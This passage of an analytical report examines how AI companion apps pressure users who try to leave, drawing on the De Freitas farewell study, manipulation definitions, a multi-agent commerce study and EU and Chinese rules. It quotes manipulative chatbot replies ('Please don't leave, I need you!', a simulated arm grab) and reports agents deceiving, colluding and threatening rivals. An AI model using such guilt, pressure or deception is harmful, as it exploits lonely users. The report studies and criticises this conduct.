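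So the teacher may have a duty, and what he should do depends on what is at stake. A small chance of causing someone a dull day doesn't outweigh the choir, but the same chance of destroying someone is harder to dismiss. The Replika user had read that deleting his account would erase his companion. He had also seen posts suggesting otherwise, but wrote that he was "not even chancing it". The firm decides whether leaving deletes the companion, and a conscientious person is easiest to hold in this way when it does.

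The firm also decides whether to build a system that raises doubt about its moral status at all. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* says that such doubt puts users in an unfortunate dilemma. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews proposals by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wants developers to avoid, as far as they can, making systems whose moral standing is radically unclear. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo add that a system should draw emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and status, so a design can err by inviting too much concern or too little.

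This policy is hard to follow when nobody knows a system's moral status, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo ask how designers could reflect disagreement among experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* advises designers not to encourage users to infer sentience from a system's humanlike behaviour or its output about itself. A firm might respond by training its chatbot to deny having feelings. If the chatbot did have feelings, the teacher would neglect a real need in good conscience. Knox and colleagues advise against expressions of vulnerability, except where the designers genuinely believe that their system deserves protection.

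A firm can avoid making a companion's possible welfare depend on one customer staying, even without settling any of this. Knox and colleagues give the example of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset the children who kept them, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved out.

### True appeals to other duties

The chatbot's messages needn't mention the chatbot to put pressure on the teacher. "You promised your daughter you'd stop drinking, and you find the evenings hardest" is true. It is a fair reminder, like the friend's reminder about moving house, if it appears when he writes that he has just opened a bottle. If it appears only when he opens the cancellation page, it serves to keep him subscribed. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, makes this point with "you promised to give it to me!", which can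 belong to a guilt trip or to a harmless conversation, and nobody can tell which from the words alone.

He can keep the promise without the app, though, with the help of a choir, a doctor or a support group. The pressure would amount to moral blackmail only if somebody took away the other ways of doing his duty.

That could happen with his mother's tablets. Suppose a neighbour used to ring her every morning to remind her to take them. The app offers to make the calls for free, the teacher accepts, and the neighbour takes a job with early shifts. A year later the firm starts charging heavily for the calls. It tells him, truthfully, that they will stop on Friday unless he pays and that nobody else is reminding her. He can't decently let her go without the reminders. This is the same as the care case, with a firm in place of the brother, and it doesn't depend on the chatbot's feelings.

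It is moral blackmail in Keller's sense if the firm offered the free calls in order to leave customers with no decent way to refuse. If nobody at the firm thought about what customers would give up, it was a careless price rise. Either way, the teacher has the same option the sister had, which is to pay for a month while he finds somebody else. Software that manages medicines, diaries and family messages could exploit far more of a user's duties than a companion that only chats.

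### Who is on the other side of the bargain?

The teacher's dread of empty evenings involves no duty, so the relevant comparison is the move case. But it isn't obvious whom he is bargaining with. Lange describes three positions (the user, the AI system and the firm that provides it) but only two agents, because the firm specifies how the system responds and can change or end it. Lange calls the firm's position Unilateral Relationship Revision Power: the firm can rewrite how the companion interacts, and the user can't hold the firm answerable within the conversation.

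In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed sexually explicit roleplay, and users then described their companions as "cold" and "distant". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that a company can also put affectionate behaviour behind a paywall.

Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, Lange argues, complaining to Christian would not reach Cyrano. Similarly, the teacher could plead with his companion about the subscription price without reaching anyone who sets it.

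Nobody in the conversation has the power to concede, and this helps the firm for the reason Schelling gave. In the earlier example with 100 points to divide, fallbacks of 30 and 10 gave a split of 60 and 40. A firm that posts a price and negotiates with nobody can do better. If the teacher's fallback is 10, he still gains by paying a price that leaves him 11, and the firm gets 89. Losing him would matter little to the firm, because he is one of very many customers.

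The customer's main protection is that other people pay the same price and some of them would leave if it rose. A firm that set individual prices using what each customer had confided would remove that protection. It would be doing what Locke's anchor seller did when he based his price on one captain's distress.

He could switch to a competitor, but another firm's chatbot would not be the one he has talked to for a year. He would be in a stronger position if his companion ran on his own computer, with settings that only he could change. Lange says no outside firm would then be able to revise it.

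How his fallback became so weak also matters. A doctor usually takes responsibility for a vulnerability that illness caused, but in Lange's view the provider of a companion app helps cause the vulnerability, through warm personas, gradually increasing intimacy and training that rewards engagement. If the app drew the teacher away from his friends, the firm is like an anchor seller who also caused the storm, and Gauthier's rule would require it to give back what it gained. But *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* reports that isolated people often seek chatbots out, so many users had poor fallbacks before they started. A chatbot that makes such a person less lonely may even improve that person's fallback.

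The firm could reply that the teacher knew he was buying a product and accepted its terms. Lange answers with the example of a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points to a disclaimer in the contract. The disclaimer doesn't cancel what she owes the client, and if she was following her firm's script, the firm owes it too. The example is convincing about reliance, but it is less clear that it shows any pressure, because Lange considers the design wrong, though possibly justifiable, even if the firm never makes a harmful change. Undercut bargaining would require the firm to use its position, for instance by raising the price because attached users won't leave, or by having the companion bring up empty evenings whenever someone tries to cancel.

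The companion's own assurances make this worse. A friend who says "I'll always be here for you" commits himself, and you can complain if he disappears. If the companion produces the same words, the teacher may feel committed in return, even though nobody in the conversation has taken on an obligation. Lange thinks a firm should either stand behind such words or design its system not to produce them.

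### Does anyone have to intend it?

Engineers may have rewarded the model for long conversations, and users who felt guilty may have stayed longer. The model may then have learned to talk about loneliness even if nobody at the firm wrote a line about it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to describe manipulation that arises in this way, without the designers' intent. It sorts definitions of manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

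By their definition, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. They represent this with a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's output, through the user's guilt, to the reward, the system has an incentive to make users feel guilty. Knox and colleagues mention a real chatbot with roughly this kind of reward, XiaoIce, whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. But having this incentive doesn't prove that a system acts on it. Possessive messages might also come from a system without the incentive, because it has learned to imitate the jealous lovers in novels.

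Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One test they review, from Hal Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. This test is difficult to apply to a language model because researchers would need to know what the model foresees.

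Another test they discuss asks whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose researchers ran the teacher's companion with simulated users who leave sooner when they feel guilty, and gave it the chance to adapt. If it kept pleading, the pleading would look like a habit. If it switched to flattery, the goal of keeping the user would explain its behaviour much better than a tendency to express sadness. In 2023 there was no agreed method for measuring intent, and a single test would not settle whether the system had it.

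An AI system's trained tendency is enough for pressure, because the teacher finds it just as hard to leave whether or not anyone planned the message. It isn't enough for moral blackmail, which has to be intended. But a good deal of pressure that falls short of moral blackmail is still wrong. A firm that learns from its own figures that pleading keeps customers, and leaves the pleading in, can't call it an oversight, as a brother who forgot a booking could. Patwardhan's conditions for coercion cover what someone brings about knowingly or recklessly, and on Baron's account a manipulator may be merely reckless.

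Klenk gives the example of software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically adopts whichever sells more. The person who switches it on wants sales and doesn't intend to trick anybody, but the winning page may still be manipulative. Definitions of manipulation that require an intention to trick people exclude this case, as well as any system that manipulates with no intention of its own.

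Klenk prefers a test of indifference, which resembles Gorin's. On this test, an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the choice of means isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. We can read "aim" as function, so the test applies to software. Klenk admits that all generative AI might then count as manipulative, and doesn't resolve that problem. He suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons.

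The comparison gives a sensible result for the lonely message. A system that aimed to show the teacher his reasons would have mentioned that singing with other people might do him good. The comparison doesn't work for the notice about the tablets, because even a system that did this perfectly would have produced the same notice. The problem there is how the alternatives disappeared, which comparing the messages can't reveal.

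### Tests that look for something hidden

Carroll and colleagues thought that manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Most of the pressure that relatives put on each other fits none of these categories. Suppose the teacher sees why the lonely message appeared, resents it, and stays in on Tuesday anyway. It would be odd to call that persuasion, and nobody has threatened him.

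The notice about the tablets may fit their scheme better. They cite Allen Wood's definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and the firm has come close to doing that. They also observed that research on AI risks had paid much less attention to coercion than to manipulation.

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a definition of manipulation that doesn't mention intention. Roughly, a system's output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition can cover the lonely message, particularly since they allow that people can be manipulated through emotions they know they are feeling. It doesn't cover the notice, which is accurate and relies on the teacher reasoning correctly about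 his mother. They also set aside exploitation and physical coercion, describing such capabilities in AI as largely hypothetical, so the paper doesn't address the notice under those categories either.

More recent definitions differ on these points. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) requires an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so and a perceived ability to deny it. A firm can easily claim that a plea was only friendliness, but a tendency that nobody intended would not count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by the vulnerabilities it exploits and says only that it "often operates covertly", so open pressure could also count.

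Klenk offers two counterexamples to the covertness test, which says that manipulation must be hidden. A house buyer can know that the estate agent baked cookies to make the place smell homely. Customers of a "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, know what is happening to them. Klenk also objects to the test on moral grounds. If the test is right, exposing manipulation ends it, so the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which puts the burden on the victims.

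Labelling the plea about loneliness "this message keeps people subscribed" might well help the teacher ignore it. The same label under the notice about the tablets would give him no information he needed, and his mother would still have nobody to ring her on Saturday morning.

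## What have AI systems been found to do, and what do the rules forbid?

The retired teacher is invented, but researchers have recorded how real companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. The abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells", but the user was played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and marked the ones they considered emotionally manipulative. They agreed on nearly every reply, but because they had worked on the study together, they already shared an idea of what to look for.

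Researchers counted 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's, 13.5 per cent of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The headline figure of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. So a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one example isn't enough to show which of these differences matters.

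Some of the replies may have been what users wanted. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer huge libraries of characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A user who chooses a possessive character can expect it to protest when she leaves.

In three sets of earlier conversations with chatbots, only about 12 to 23 per cent contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some groups of the longest, more than half contained one. So the people who talk to chatbots the longest are the most likely to see these replies.

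### Did the replies keep people talking?

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five messages taken from the real apps, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the neutral goodbye stayed 16 seconds on average.

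The table gives the average stay after each of the other messages and each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the app test. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some replies must have used more than one tactic. The last column uses this report's classification, not the researchers'.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Message tested | Average stay | Closest category |
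|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 seconds | Open pressure |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | Open pressure, or deception if the user believes a false claim |
| Demanding a response | 20% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | Open pressure |
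| Hinting that the user will miss something | 16% | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | Mild open pressure, or deception if there is nothing to say |
| Restraining the user | 13% | A described grab at the arm, then "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | Coercion, but only in pretence |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Open pressure |

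The grab at the arm uses the language of force, and one participant replied, "Are you threatening me?" But Jessie could not physically hold anyone, and the screen had a button for ending the conversation. A threat to delete the user's photographs, for example, would have been real coercion. The promise of "one more thing" hardly counts as pressure, because it makes staying more attractive without making leaving more unpleasant.

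All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. According to the abstract, they increased engagement, measured by the number of messages people sent, by up to 14 times. People sent an average of 3.6 messages after "one more thing" and 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone replies to "take care" and because people have to write back to hear the "one more thing".

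The plea that Jessie needed the user, which comes closest to emotional blackmail, kept people an average of only 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. Individual times varied widely, so a few people who kept chatting probably account for much of that average. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least once more after one of the five messages. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Among those who received the plea, 54 per cent answered politely and 21 per cent objected. One person assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough", after further pleas about being left alone.

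Participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement, but guilt and entertainment did not. Curiosity mattered most after "one more thing", while anger led people to write more without staying longer. These ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between messages, because people gave them after the conversation and the researchers could not assign feelings at random. De Freitas and colleagues had also doubted that a brief, one-off chat would make people feel very guilty.

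This is an important limit because the teacher has talked to his companion every evening for a year, while these people had known Jessie for fifteen minutes and were leaving because the researchers had told them to. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. That shows that a curiosity hook doesn't need a long acquaintance, but it is little evidence of whether a plea would work better on someone who has become attached.

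Pleading may also lose a firm customers. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea and 43 after "one more thing". If people do what they say they would, firms have a commercial reason to remove the pleas and keep the curiosity hooks. But someone who already depends on a companion may well complain about it and keep using it.

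None of the tested messages depended on anything the user had confided, relied on a real duty, or removed another way of meeting such a duty. The study is therefore good evidence that companion apps openly pressure people who want to leave, but it doesn't document undercut bargaining or moral blackmail. It also leaves open whether developers wrote instructions for the replies or the models picked them up in training.

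### Models bargaining with each other

There is some evidence of AI systems exploiting a weak bargaining position, but it comes from business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf. The agents were built on 13 models and ran rival vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations of a year's trading. Each agent began with $500 and instructions to run its business profitably. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

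A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Li and colleagues classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. When two other models repeated the sorting, the figures were 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. One author also labelled 50 emails by hand, and the first model's labels matched 92 per cent of these. This check wasn't independent, because the same author had written the sorting rules.

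False claims made up about 65 per cent of the misaligned emails and collusion about 21 per cent. That leaves roughly 14 per cent, or about 45 emails, for manipulation and threats together, which is less than 2 per cent of all the emails.

Li and colleagues define manipulation as gaining an unfair advantage through unequal power, psychological pressure, or framing that misleads without being demonstrably false. One of their examples, exploiting a trading partner's operational distress (such as an empty machine), is close to undercut bargaining. But another is artificial urgency, which is usually deceptive, so even the small group of manipulative emails doesn't isolate honest pressure. The sorting models' disagreements about how to interpret an email were mostly over manipulation.

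Li and colleagues found that agents short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, but they found no evidence that stronger models exploited weaker ones more than others did. The link with stock shortages was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when the other two models sorted the emails. It is a little like the finding that anxious people use guilt more on their partners.

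The study suggests that models can start exploiting another party's difficulties without being told to, but trading agents are weak evidence about close relationships. The agents had no friendship to lose, and one that mentions an empty machine to a rival isn't confiding a fear. The target was always another program, so the pressure didn't depend on anyone feeling guilty or lonely. Businesses also expect their rivals to look after their own profits, whereas the teacher doesn't expect to be bargaining when he describes his evenings.

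Tests in which models threatened to disclose someone's secrets concern coercion, and Li and colleagues likewise put threats in a category of their own.

### Does European law forbid an honest guilt appeal?

Suppose the teacher opens the cancellation page and sees the true reminder about his promise to his daughter. He feels guilty, closes the page and pays for another year.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's official guidance, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), isn't binding, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. What the rules forbid therefore depends mainly on the wording of the Act.

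The ban on manipulative techniques, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, she makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

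The message to the teacher might be purposefully manipulative, though it isn't subliminal or deceptive. The Act doesn't require manipulation to be secret. Its preamble mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, which could include the mother's guilt trip in Cohen's example, which her daughter sees through but gives in to anyway. The word "purposefully" may be hard to apply if nobody wrote the message and the model just learned that such messages keep people subscribed.

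It is harder to show that the message impaired his ability to make an informed decision. It contained nothing false, and it may have reminded him of something he preferred to forget. A regulator would have to argue that guilt stopped him from thinking about other ways to keep his promise. This argument is reasonable, but the firm could answer that he knew about all the alternatives and chose the app.

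The harm also has to be significant, and paying for another year's subscription probably isn't significant harm. It would be different if he gave up the choir, stopped seeing people and began drinking more. A single honest appeal is probably lawful, but the preamble includes harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could look at a year of such messages together.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the farewell tactics fit the Act's description of subliminal manipulation. This seems mistaken, since people could read every message and some objected to them. The measured effects were also far too small to count as significant harm. If the tactics do break the law, it is more likely because of their effects on heavy users over months, which the experiments didn't measure.

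### Are attachment and loneliness on the list?

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include loneliness or attachment to a companion.

This ban would probably not help a prosperous man of forty whose wife has just left him, though he may find it as hard as the teacher does to give up a companion. A lawyer might argue that his loneliness is a social situation, but the preamble's examples are people living in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. They are vulnerable because of their position in society, whereas loneliness can affect anyone.

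The teacher has a better chance. If he is isolated because he has retired and several friends have died, his vulnerability is arguably due to his age. Someone whose loneliness is linked to long-term depression might similarly rely on disability. But it would be strange if two equally lonely people who received the same message had different rights because only one of them could connect his loneliness to an item on the list.

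For the people it does cover, this ban fits honest pressure better than the ban on manipulative techniques does. It applies if the system exploits the person's vulnerability, materially distorts their behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, even if it doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. So the firm can't defend itself just by pointing out that the message was true and that the teacher understood it.

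The forty-year-old man has to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which protects everyone. To use it, he must show that the message interfered with his ability to decide. That is difficult when the pressure comes from an accurate description of how lonely he will be.

### China's rules on letting people leave

China has rules specifically for companion services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), five government bodies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service and work assistants that don't do this, so they wouldn't cover the vending-machine agents either.

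Article 8 of these rules forbids providers from pandering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage users' real relationships. It also forbids using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Under Article 10, providers may not aim for the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

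Unlike the European list, these Chinese rules forbid a provider to make a user dependent even if the user hasn't proved that he belongs to a vulnerable group. This fits Lange's point that companion firms help create the vulnerability they profit from.

It is still uncertain whether Article 8 covers the message to the teacher. The rules don't define emotional manipulation, and staying subscribed may be reasonable for someone who stays sober with the app's help. The case against the firm would be stronger if it had spent the year discouraging him from going out.

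Article 19 is more useful because it doesn't depend on a definition of manipulation. Providers must offer an easy way to exit, stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. Users can ask by typing a keyword, so a typed goodbye may be enough. If it is, a chatbot that answered "I need you" or "one more thing" and kept the chat open for a reply would seem to break the rule, even if the statement were true. A brief "take care" before the session closed would presumably be fine.

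But the teacher was cancelling a subscription, not just ending a chat. A full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), uses the word for logging out, which suggests that Article 19 is about ending a session. If so, a firm could close the chat as soon as he said goodnight and still show him the message about his daughter when he tried to cancel.

Cui Jingzi proposes clearer wording in *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (法治日报, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily. Once a user says he wants to stop, the system should respond immediately and not use emotional pressure to make leaving harder. The proposed wording would cover an honest guilt appeal at the end of a chat, and arguably one on a cancellation page.

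The Chinese rules give some groups extra protection, mainly children and old people. For example, providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and must give older users guidance on healthy use. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion and want mental condition to count as well. Their proposal could help the man of forty if he had become depressed, but not if he was only lonely.

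A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum is 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. These fines are small for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down tools for creating personalised companions as the rules came into force. This protects other people from becoming attached, but users who were already attached to one of these companions would lose it.

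The European and Chinese rules don't help much with the telephone calls about the mother's tablets. The firm's notice is true, and the teacher makes a sensible decision if he pays. Article 20 of the Chinese rules generally requires providers to tell users in advance that they are closing a service, but this firm is only raising its price. The teacher would benefit more from a rule requiring three months' notice of a price rise, because he could probably find somebody else to ring his mother in that time.
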